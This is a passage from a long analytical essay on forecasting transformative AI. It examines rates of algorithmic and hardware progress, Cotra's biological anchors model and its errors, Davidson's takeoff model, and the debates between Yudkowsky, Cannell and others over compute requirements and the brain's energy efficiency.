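| Chess at 2021 level, 2013 to 2021 | 19 months | 1.5 times |
| Six fields, Grace | 13 to 36 months | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
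| Optimisation problems, 1996 to 2017 | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012 to 2019 | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Language models, Ho and colleagues | 8 months | 3 times |
| AI models, range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 5 to 12 months | 2 to 6 times |

Differences between fields explain some of this spread, but even within one field, the gain from better algorithms depends on the amount of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues compared modern language models with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. All the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed to match a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained with 10^15 FLOP by a factor of only 7.9. At 10^16 FLOP, they put the total gain at a factor of perhaps 20, less than the improvement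 in hardware. The gains were much greater at the far larger scale of 2023 models.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that most of the progress came from very few steps. At 2023 levels of compute, the change from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. If the total gain were 1,000-fold, that change would account for a factor of about 145 and everything else for a factor of 7. Most of the remainder came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. They concluded that long periods of small refinements alternate with rare changes of design, so progress is less smooth than a yearly rate suggests.

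Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* makes a related distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent algorithms, partly according to whether developers used them only in their largest models. The study tested innovations that had appeared in several families of models, but left out a full mixture-of-experts design, which divides a model into specialised parts, because it needed too much compute. The methods that help most at large scale are the hardest for any researcher with a small budget to test, so small experiments can underestimate progress.

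Whether algorithms have improved faster than hardware depends on how hardware is measured. The compute that a dollar buys has grown about 1.3 times a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so algorithms, at 3 times a year, have improved much faster. But the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about 5 times a year, mainly because developers spend more. By that measure, algorithmic progress of 2 to 6 times a year would account for 30% to 53% of the growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale.

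The uncertainty about algorithms matters more if spending stops growing. Suppose the requirement is a million times today's supply of compute. If physical compute keeps growing 5 times a year, the wait is four to six years, depending on how fast algorithms improve. If it grows only 1.3 times a year, because chips get cheaper but spending stays flat, the wait is seven to fourteen years.

### Yudkowsky's two backtests

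Yudkowsky tested the idea of a steady multiplier by applying it to the past. Cotra's model assumed that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years. If so, he argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a researcher with old methods should be able to match a later achievement by using a modest multiple of the compute. He gave two examples:

- Someone using only methods from before 2017, and so without Transformers, should be able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, with about twice its compute.
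- Someone using only 2006 methods should be able to play Go at professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo.

Each multiple depends only on the number of halvings in the period. Two years allow about one halving, and the ten years between 2006 and AlphaGo allow three or four. Yudkowsky extended the calculation to the whole deep learning era and got about a 50-fold gain by 2021. He thought it absurd that 50 times as much compute could have made up for everything researchers had learned since 2006, when they were only beginning to find ways to train networks with several layers.

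For GPT-2, the evidence mostly supports him. Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of 7.9 even at a very small scale, and GPT-2 used far more compute than that. Some of their gain comes from innovations after 2019, but most of the progress they measured at larger scales came from the Transformer. A multiple of two is therefore almost certainly too low. But they still estimate a finite gain from the Transformer, which suggests that enough extra compute could have made up for the older design, though the amount needed would have been large.

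A two-year period that includes the arrival of the Transformer is also an unusually hard test of an average rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who defended the general structure of Cotra's model, thought ordinary progress was slower than one halving every two and a half years, but that important ideas arriving about once a decade made the average faster. If so, a forecast based on the average would predict too little progress in years with a breakthrough and too much in the others. This is a reasonable defense of a thirty-year forecast, but not of a three-year one.

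The Go example is harder to answer. A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* wrote that KataGo, a program that uses a trained neural network, reached the rank of a strong amateur on an online Go server while running on a single processor core and hardly searching ahead. The commenter added that older programs can't reach this rank even on large computer clusters. If that is right, 2006 methods would have fallen well short of professional level even with 16 times AlphaGo's compute.

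Cotra could reply that her rate wasn't meant to cover such cases. The notes that Alexander quotes distinguish steady improvements from breakthroughs, which make an impossible or astronomically expensive task feasible, and her halving time includes only the steady improvements. This reply defends the rate, but the rate then describes only part of how knowledge grows, and a forecaster has to estimate the chance of a breakthrough some other way.

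The Go commenter's conclusion was nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's. Modern Go programs combine neural networks with fairly old search techniques, and the commenter thought the programs had improved mainly because new hardware made the networks practical. People can therefore credit the same advance to either knowledge or hardware.

### Shulman, Kosoy and Xu on the share of hardware

Shulman thinks forecasters should focus mainly on compute because it has grown the most. He also attributes part of software progress to better hardware, since faster machines let researchers run more experiments and train larger networks, and make it worthwhile to develop methods that need a lot of compute. In the discussion of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he accepted that when two inputs rise together, you can't tell from that alone which mattered more. He pointed instead to tests of old and new software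 on old and new machines, and to sudden changes in supply, such as when graphics chips became available for general computing. He thought this evidence mostly suggested that hardware mattered more, especially if you count the software it made possible as part of its contribution.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) supports him. It examined chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement. But it also found that steady gains required exponential growth in computing power. Steiner used the same pattern in chess to object to Shulman. If each doubling of compute adds little, many doublings don't show that compute caused most of the progress.

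Suppose, for example, that performance is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.2, multiplied by the number of researchers. If compute grows by eight orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by two, compute raises performance by 1.6 orders of magnitude and researchers raise it by two. The researchers contribute more even though compute has grown by a factor a million times larger. To give compute most of the weight, Shulman therefore needs evidence of how much each input improves performance, as well as how fast it has grown. The study of five fields provides some evidence of this for past progress, but not for tasks that no machine has yet done.

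Kosoy doubted that the claim would hold in some obvious test cases. She asked whether alpha-beta search could match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in compute, and whether chatbots in the style of Eliza, a 1960s program that answered from simple scripts, could compete with GPT-3 however large they became. She also asked whether support vector machines, a popular learning method before deep learning, could match modern image recognition with the same training data and any amount of compute.

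Xu replied that each algorithm benefits from extra compute only over a certain range. He thought a new algorithm may do only slightly better than an old one within the old one's range. He proposed crediting algorithms only with their gain in efficiency, and crediting hardware with the extra performance that comes from newer algorithms' larger range.

Xu's account fits the chess results well. The compute that Fritz and Stockfish need to play at the 1995 level differs by a factor of 50. Both can use extra compute at that level, but Fritz can't reach the 2015 level. The account also explains how Shulman and Kosoy could disagree about the same history. The improvement required both extra compute and algorithms that could use a wider range of it, so how to divide the credit is a matter of convention. For a forecaster, that division matters less than how promptly researchers find each new algorithm.

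Kosoy drew a testable prediction from Xu's account. If researchers quickly find the best algorithm for whatever compute they have, they should match the brain by the time they have as much compute as it uses, because the brain's algorithm can't be better than the best. They might match it earlier if evolution found a poor algorithm. But developers passed Moravec's figure for the brain years ago without producing human-level AI. Xu's account could still be right if Moravec's figure was too low, if training needs far more compute than running, or if the brain uses an algorithm that researchers can't easily find. In the last case, the history of smooth progress would be little help in predicting when they will find it.

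### Whether 2020 methods could reach the target

Xu tried to make the forecast precise by expressing everything in effective compute, with 2020 as the base year. A forecaster estimates how many FLOP a developer would need to build the target system with 2020 algorithms, then extrapolates the supply of effective compute until it meets that requirement.

Kosoy asked what the requirement in 2020 units could mean. If 2020 algorithms stop improving with more compute before they reach the target, then no practical amount of compute would be enough, and one FLOP of a better algorithm has no fixed value in 2020 units. She doubted that a single curve of performance against compute would hold across very different algorithms. Even if one did, a forecaster would need a scale for comparing machines with people, something like an Elo rating for the real world.

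Kokotajlo answered that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough with 2020 algorithms, and asked anyone who disagreed to name what would prevent it. Kosoy replied that she had asked what the number meant, not how large it was. But his answer gives the number a meaning, because it describes something a developer could in principle do. It also makes the dispute a factual one about whether 2020 methods resemble an old chess program that still gains a lot from more computing power or one that has nearly stopped improving. Nobody can test this, because 10^35 FLOP is about a billion times the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. If 2020 methods would fail at any scale, a forecaster can still measure effective compute for the tasks those methods can do, but no amount of it in 2020 units corresponds to human-level AI.

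## Cotra's 2020 forecast and where it went wrong

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated the total compute, in FLOP, that would be enough to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 algorithms, and then estimated when a developer could afford it. Kosoy and Kokotajlo were arguing about this same compute requirement. Moravec had instead estimated the speed of a machine that could run a human-level mind, with only a rough allowance for training one. Cotra defined TAI roughly as AI that could raise the growth of the world economy from about 3% a year to about 30%.

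### Defining the requirement

Cotra defined the requirement for 2020 as the least compute that would train a transformative model with that year's architectures and algorithms, if researchers had two to five years to work out the design. The requirement falls with each later year because algorithms improve. She assumed researchers would have the training data and simulated environments they needed, so a shortage of either could delay AI beyond her dates.

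The brain is not part of this definition. Cotra used biology only as evidence about how large the requirement might be, and she assigned a probability to each biological figure instead of assuming that a machine with the brain's power would be enough. This improves on Moravec's method, although the requirement is still something nobody can observe.

Kokotajlo's thought experiment *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude) tries to make the definition concrete. It asks what researchers could build with the ideas they already have and a trillion times as much compute. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so a trillion times as much is 10^35 FLOP, the figure Kokotajlo gave Kosoy. Cotra assigned a total of 65% probability to the hypotheses whose median requirement is below 10^35 FLOP.

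The thought experiment lets people argue about particular engineering projects, which they understand better than synapses. But it can't settle the argument, because nobody has experience of training at that scale. Cotra argued that without this experience, even experts could not be confident that a vastly larger training run would fail, but the same reasoning applies to confidence that it would succeed.

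### From a brain to a training run

Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote the comparison of four estimation methods that Open Philanthropy commissioned, judged in 2020 that 10^15 FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. That is ten times Moravec's 1998 figure of 10^14 and a hundred times his 1988 figure of 10^13. Cotra cites Carlsmith's estimate that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each of which passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second. The computing power required also depends on how many operations a computer needs to reproduce the effect of one signal.

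Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 10^16, because engineers' designs seemed less sophisticated than the brain. She relied partly on a brief comparison by Christiano, who had found that human inventions typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. In the terms used earlier, she set the conversion rate k for running a mind at 10, with a wide spread around it.

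To get from running to training, she multiplied three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. N is the number of examples the model must learn from. H is the effective horizon length, measured in subjective seconds per example. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* defines it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model improves or worsens its performance. A model trained to predict the next word gets this feedback at once, but one learning to run a company might not get it for years.

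Cotra estimated the number of training examples from the size of the model. Assuming about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, she estimated that a transformative model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. She then used a scaling law, a formula fitted to existing models, in which the number of examples grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8.

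A larger brain estimate therefore raises the training requirement in two ways, because a larger model needs more computation per example and more examples. If F rises tenfold, training compute rises by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 63. This weakens the argument that large errors in the brain estimate hardly matter. If supply doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold error would delay Moravec's date by 15 years, but it would delay the date in Cotra's neural network calculation by about 27 years.

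Cotra was even less certain about the horizon length and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Short horizons might be enough for customer service, routine coding and much of a personal assistant's work. But she thought transformative AI might also need people's ability to learn complex new skills over months, which evolution had selected for over whole generations.

Most training would involve a mixture of horizons, and the average is extremely sensitive to the mixture. In one of her models, a fraction q of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, a fraction q of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. The second case requires about 150,000 times as much compute as the first for the same number of examples. Forecasters have no biological measurement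 from which to determine q.

### The six anchors

Cotra used this calculation for three of her hypotheses, one each for short, medium and long horizons. A fourth, the genome anchor, keeps the long horizon but assumes far fewer parameters, one for each of the 750 million bytes in the human genome. She doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model. She calculated that if the hypothesis were right, training a model to learn new video games quickly might have cost only about $2.25 million, yet nobody had trained one.

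The lifetime anchor treats growing up as the training run. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, performs

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra thought this figure was far too low. GPT-3 had already learned from about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft, from about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also inherit useful knowledge from evolution. She multiplied the figure by 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary, to get 10^27.

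The evolution anchor counts the computation in every animal brain since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that at any moment about 10^21 creatures were alive, each with a nervous system like a tiny nematode worm's, performing 10^4 FLOP per second. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP per second. Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds, so the total is

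10^25 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP

She then adjusted all six distributions to reflect that nobody had yet built transformative AI. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. She reasoned that if that much compute were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI. She therefore ruled out values below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values up to 10^27, which removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one. The table gives the medians after this adjustment.

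| Hypothesis | Main assumption | Median requirement in 2020, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a childhood, with a large allowance for inefficiency | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Each example takes up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Each example takes minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
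| Long horizon | Each example typically takes about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than evolution used | No estimate | 10% |

Other accounts give different numbers. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP and counts five anchors. An account by CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, the reverse of Cotra's weights.

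Cotra admitted that her weights depended on intuitions that could differ from person to person. David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020 (*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*), objected mainly to her "ecumenical" approach, which treats the anchors as rival hypotheses in a weighted mixture. If the anchors were independent measurements of the same quantity, a statistician would average them, giving the most precise ones the most weight, and the result would be less uncertain than any single anchor. Cotra's approach is safer here because the anchors make incompatible assumptions, such as that training is nearly as efficient as a childhood and that it is as wasteful as evolution.

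The evolution anchor was meant to be close to an upper limit. Cotra argued that AI had already matched some evolved skills, such as recognising objects, with vastly less compute than evolution used. AlphaStar's whole training run used less than evolution did in one second. But her total for evolution counts only the computation in animals' brains. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* points out that anyone who repeated evolution on a computer would also have to simulate an environment, which could take far more compute than storing text or running an Atari game. Cotra's 10% probability that the requirements exceed the evolution anchor allows for this in principle, and she assumes that in those cases transformative AI will not arrive this century.

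### What later training runs showed about the anchors

Developers passed the unadjusted lifetime figure within a few years. *Takeoff speeds update*, a later revision of this kind of forecast, puts GPT-4's training at about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, thirty times that figure. The largest runs of 2025 were probably above 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the figure, yet the world economy is growing far more slowly than 30% a year. A brain's lifetime of computation is therefore not enough to produce such growth with the methods developers have used so far.

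Cotra's adjusted figure of 10^28 is harder to test because it assumes 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year, each FLOP in 2025 was worth 243 FLOP in 2020, so a 2025 run of 10^26 FLOP was equivalent to about 2.4 × 10^28 in 2020. That is slightly above the median for the lifetime hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, there was about a 50% chance that more would be necessary, so this evidence only roughly halves its odds.

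Alexander argues that recent systems have also ruled out the short-horizon anchor. He cites METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. By early 2026, AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and some that take hours, but had not transformed the world. However, METR measures how long a task takes a person, whereas Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs before it gets useful feedback in training. A model that learned mainly by predicting the next word, and can now do an hour's work, has transferred short-horizon training to a longer task. Cotra listed such transfer as a reason short horizons might be enough. METR's results are therefore better evidence for the short-horizon hypothesis than against it, although developers also train models on longer tasks.

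Alexander has better support for his claim that the choice of anchor made little difference to the date. The high and low anchors roughly cancel, and keeping only the medium-horizon one barely changes the forecast. He is unsure whether this shows that the method worked or that Cotra was lucky.

### Price, spending and algorithms

Cotra split the supply side into the price of compute, developers' willingness to spend, and algorithmic progress. According to Alexander, she assumed that effective compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year and that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. These figures imply that physical compute would grow by a factor of about 2.8 a year (3.6 / 1.3).

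Cotra did not expect growth to continue at one rate indefinitely. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing requirement every three and a half years under the lifetime hypothesis and every three years under the short horizon. In both cases, she assumed they could eventually reduce it by about a factor of 100. She warned that her price forecasts were unreliable after 2040. These inputs produced the median of 2052 that *Biological Anchors* reports.

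*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* compares Cotra's inputs with those of participants in a forecasting tournament. It finds that much of the difference between the resulting dates comes from how quickly Cotra and the participants expect compute prices to halve. The paper gives little weight to the participants' long-range price forecasts because their figures for 2024 and 2030 already looked badly wrong. It settles on the most aggressive of their figures, which was close to Cotra's.

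### The error in the growth rate

Alexander based his assessment on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the assumptions behind Cotra's model and a later one by Tom Davidson against data from Epoch AI. Cotra had assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Physical compute alone happened to grow 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms multiplied that by three. Her forecasts for prices and spending were fairly close. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall. She had also ignored that developers were training their models for longer.

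Suppose that the requirement is twelve orders of magnitude above what developers used in 2020. If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, they reach it in about 22 years, in 2042. If it grows 10.7 times a year, they reach it in about 12 years, in 2032. A forecaster who assumed 3.6-fold growth would have had to overestimate the requirement by a factor of about 300,000 to make the same ten-year error. Cotra spent most of her effort on the anchors, but only the largest mistakes about biology would have mattered as much as a mistake about the growth rate.

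Cotra's median was 2052, while the simple calculation gives 2042, partly because she expected growth to slow. Her limits on algorithmic progress now look doubtful too. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would have achieved a hundredfold gain in just over four years, by about the end of 2024. Either those limits were much too low, or the gains researchers have measured on language models only partly carry over to a transformative task.

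The published figures for the error vary. *Takeoff speeds update*, which appears to be Crox's comparison, gives growth of about 12 times a year, compared with 2.5 in the original version of Davidson's model. At those rates, twelve orders of magnitude would take about 11 years instead of 30. Both pairs of figures support the same conclusion about the main source of error.

Cotra had warned readers that algorithmic progress was the part of the model on which she had spent the least time. She chose a slower rate than the 16-month halving that Hernandez and Brown had measured, partly because researchers could work directly on improving a benchmark score but could not yet do so for a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She saw "massive room for judgment" and expected many readers to change her assumption.

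These reasons were sensible, but they led her to adjust the halving time in the wrong direction. Using the 16-month halving time unchanged would have raised the growth in effective compute to about 4.7 times a year and cut the wait in the example to 18 years. That would have corrected only about a third of the error. Most of the rest came from treating progress on an easy image-recognition task as typical of progress at the frontier. A smaller part came from physical compute, which grew faster than she had assumed.

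### Davidson's model and the 2030 date

In 2023, Davidson published a revised forecast that added a feedback loop. As AI systems automate more AI research, hardware and algorithms improve faster, which produces better AI systems. Alexander reports that this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The feedback loop can't explain why Cotra's date now looks late, because automated research has so far had little effect on the trend.

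Davidson also replaced the single threshold with a range. AI that can perform 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, needs less compute than AI that can perform all of them. He called this difference the effective FLOP gap, and his central estimate for it was four orders of magnitude. He added another two for the increase from 1% to 20%. A task counts as automatable only if organisations would find it profitable to hand over to AI after at most a year of adapting their tools and methods. The range lets forecasters look for partial automation before the final date, which neither Moravec's nor Cotra's calculation made possible.

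Alexander writes that when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the date for human-level AI came out at 2030. He takes this as good news for forecasting, since correcting just two parameters would have produced a prescient forecast. But *Takeoff speeds update* describes two separate changes to the model, and only one of them concerns growth:

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
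|---|---|
| Original inputs | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The forecast of about 2030 averages scenarios that include both changes. Correcting only the growth rate gives late 2034, so the rest of the shift depends on a new estimate of the computing power required.

*Takeoff speeds update* cuts the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a factor of 5,000, using 2022 algorithms as the base. It first assumes that the best AI systems of 2024, with about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. It then adds the compute Davidson thought necessary to reach 100%. This is better evidence than a brain measurement because it starts from what AI systems can do. But the post acknowledges that the 2.5% is hard to establish empirically, and that the result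 would change substantially if the true figure were 0.25% or 15%. Davidson's figure for the additional compute is also an estimate, based partly on how animals' abilities vary with brain size.

The corrected model therefore still has the weakness that Yudkowsky identified in Moravec's. Epoch AI's data establish the growth rate fairly well, but someone has to judge how much compute full automation needs. The conservative scenario assumes 1% automation in 2024 and a gap of eight orders of magnitude, which raises the requirement to 10^35. Because it also assumes slower growth, full automation moves to about 2036. The aggressive scenario assumes 10% automation and a gap of four and a half orders of magnitude, so AI would automate every task by the end of 2026.

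### nostalgebraist, Hobbhahn and the charge of conformity

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model merely repackaged the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, people will eventually have enough for AI, even by a method as wasteful as simulating evolution. Alexander rejects this because the model was still useful for calculating a date from its assumptions, and because AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law ends.

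That answer works for the early part of Cotra's distribution, where spending and algorithms have driven most of the growth, but less well for the later part. *Takeoff speeds update* estimates that spending can grow at its recent pace only until about 2030, when the leading companies would each need hundreds of billions of dollars to build the next data centres. A forecast that extends twenty years beyond that depends much more on the price of chips. Nostalgebraist was therefore right that the model's later dates depended heavily on Moore's law.

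His passing remark about algorithms has held up best. He said Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things". He could make this criticism because she was open about what she had researched.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data and correctly expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for how fast prices fall and algorithms improve, rather than distributions that change over time.

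Cotra's table shows how much the growth rate matters. Starting from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, growth of 3.6 times a year gives developers about 4 × 10^28 by 2030, in 2020 terms. Only the lifetime hypothesis, with a weight of 5%, has a median below that. Growth of 10.7 times a year gives them about 2 × 10^33, which also exceeds the short-horizon median and nearly reaches the genome median. The hypotheses within reach then carry at least 25% of the weight. A forecaster who considered both growth rates plausible would have reported a much higher chance of AI by 2030 without changing any anchor. Cotra let readers change the inputs and offered conservative and aggressive versions, but her main forecast gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as today's typical estimate.

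A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, suggested instead that social pressure may have determined in advance which dates were acceptable. If Cotra had chosen a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date within that range. In 2022 she moved her median earlier, to 2040, as opinion around her was also shifting toward earlier dates. She wrote that the change came mostly from further thought and conversation, not new events. The reader added that she made the revision before the release of ChatGPT, when opinion shifted most, which counts somewhat against the theory.

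Another commenter, apparently Alexander, answered that Cotra had little freedom to choose a different rate, because only one suitable study existed. The first reader pointed out that her 2022 revision made about five changes that brought the date forward, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. So the model had enough adjustable inputs to give other dates. This weakens any claim that the anchors alone produced a date in the 2050s, but it doesn't show that anyone adjusted the inputs to please colleagues, a charge that is almost impossible to test.

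### Agreement with current opinion

Alexander gives Cotra credit for betting that progress would be smooth and measurable. Developers have built the data centres she expected, and performance has continued to improve with effective compute. The main exception he notes is the arrival around 2024 of models that use more compute to reason before they answer. Cotra's requirement covers only training, so it leaves out improvements from using more compute to run a model. Alexander thinks this omission was too small to explain her error.

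Alexander goes further when he says that Cotra's corrected model gives about the right date. His evidence is that 2030 "matches the current vibes". Nobody has observed the arrival of transformative AI, so he can compare the model's date only with other people's forecasts, which he says now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Those forecasts are not independent of the model, because many of the forecasters have looked at the same growth in compute and the same benchmark results, and some have read Cotra.

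Crox also made the comparison with five years of data that Cotra did not have. It shows that better inputs in 2020 would have led her to an earlier date, but not that anyone could have chosen those inputs at the time, or that the date is correct. *Takeoff speeds update* makes claims that people can check sooner. In its central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026 and half of them by the end of 2027. Checking those claims will require an agreed way to measure the share of tasks AI can automate, which the post could only estimate roughly for 2024.

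## What the stronger critique assumes

In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that nobody knows how much ability a given amount of compute will produce. He also claimed that forecasters should therefore discard biological estimates instead of widening the range around them, and that Cotra's dates were too late. The first claim alone gives no reason to expect AI before 2050 rather than after it, so many forecasters' shift to earlier dates since then doesn't support the whole critique.

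The two stronger claims need further premises. Discarding the brain estimate makes sense only if the compute requirement has almost nothing to do with how much the brain computes, and calling Cotra's dates too late makes sense only if the requirement is probably lower than she assumed, or falling faster. Yudkowsky gave few dates. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he wrote that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050, and *Biological Anchors* notes that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

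### Building a mind more cheaply than a brain

Yudkowsky is confident that someone who knew enough could build a mind as capable as a human's that used fewer operations per second than the brain. He likes to imagine a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995, which ran at no more than about 100 MIPS, or 10^8 operations per second. If the brain uses 10^15, as Carlsmith estimates, the textbook's program would need at most a ten-millionth as many.

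His main argument is about speed. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that the brain completes any quick perceptual task in no more than 100 successive steps. A chip can perform a billion successive steps a second. A fast machine can do the work of many slow ones by taking their jobs in turn, but many slow machines can't speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the last. For example, finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million takes about 20 comparisons if each can depend on the previous one, but a million if they must all be made at once.

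The brain has up to 100 steps, so it could manage the 20 comparisons too. A chip gains only on tasks whose most efficient method needs more sequential steps than the brain has time for. Yudkowsky is right that the chip has an advantage, but his argument doesn't establish how large it is for the tasks that make up human-level intelligence.

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that memory limits what a fast machine can do, because a processor that works through one instruction at a time often has to wait for data. He calculates that even a perfectly dense machine ten centimetres square would manage only a few billion operations a second on programs that read memory at random. With ten watts, a designer can have a huge, slow memory or a small, fast one, and Cannell thinks evolution favoured the huge one for good reason.

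Judging by his figures, operations per second also seem to be the wrong thing to count. By his estimate, a single graphics chip from 2021 computed fast enough to run a network the size of the brain at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the necessary memory. A developer would need about 1,000 chips to run one copy, so the first artificial brain would cost about a thousand times what a count of operations implies. The same chips could then run 1,000 copies at once.

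Yudkowsky next argues that transistors are exact and synapses are noisy. Exact parts can easily imitate noisy ones, but building an exact adding machine from noisy parts takes many more of them. This explains why a cheap calculator beats people at arithmetic. Precision matters less for recognising objects or understanding language, because neural networks don't need much of it. Cannell cites research finding that they learn well with only five to eight bits per parameter.

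Finally, Yudkowsky makes an argument from energy efficiency. ATP synthase, an enzyme that supplies cells with energy, is over 1.5 billion years old and may be close to perfectly efficient. He says the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the physical limit. Neurons are much older than human intelligence, so evolution has had even less time to improve the brain's software than its hardware. He concludes that the software isn't even 1% efficient.

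The physical limit he refers to is the Landauer limit, the least energy that a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature the limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Estimates of how far the brain is from it differ enormously because they count different things:

| Estimate | Energy use compared with the limit | What the limit assumes |
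|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | About 500,000 times | The minimum at the brain's temperature |
| Cannell | Within about 10 times | A conventional computer of the brain's size |
| Ma and Guo | 1.26 times | Erasing the electrical waveforms of a model brain |
| Measurements in blowflies | About 17 million times | Erasing one bit of visual information |

Cannell's result depends on the engineering assumptions that a reliable bit requires about 50 times the Landauer minimum energy, that wires always waste energy, and that a synapse does the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication with about 100,000 charge carriers. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes all three. According to that reply, a digital machine could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell's figure is about 6,000, nearly 20,000 times as much. Cannell answered that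 he was describing conventional computers, which can't recover the energy they use to represent a bit.

Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo based their estimate on a model brain. They grouped digital copies of neurons into clusters and arranged them to use as little energy as possible, according to Wang's *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (2026). *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* compares the 3 watts that the brain uses for computing and communication with their calculated minimum of 2.37 watts. But Ma and Guo assume that each new stretch of electrical waveform erases the old one. If only part of the waveform carries useful information, the true minimum is lower and the brain wastes more energy. They call their limit a rough reference.

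The blowfly figure comes from *Brain activity and cognition*, which reports that a fly uses about 5 × 10^-14 joules per bit of visual information. The same passage equates this with 10,000 molecules of ATP, but that many molecules release only roughly 300,000 times the limit, close to Yudkowsky's figure for the brain. Either way, the fly is far above the limit. The physicist Jess Riedel also thought it very unlikely that the brain comes near the limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020). He pointed out that biological systems sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

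Yudkowsky is therefore probably right about the Landauer limit, and Cannell may still be right that no ordinary computer will get much closer to it than the brain does. Neither result settles how much compute a mind needs, as a simple equation makes clear:

energy per thought = energy per operation × operations per thought

The physical estimates concern the energy per operation, but a forecaster needs the number of operations per thought, which depends on software. Cannell's article explicitly leaves software aside, and one participant in the later discussion pointed out that rewriting a program doesn't change the thermodynamic efficiency of the machine that runs it. Yudkowsky argues by analogy that since evolution left a lot of waste in the brain's hardware, it probably left a lot in the software too. This is a reasonable argument that the brain isn't optimal, but it doesn't include an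 estimate of the waste.

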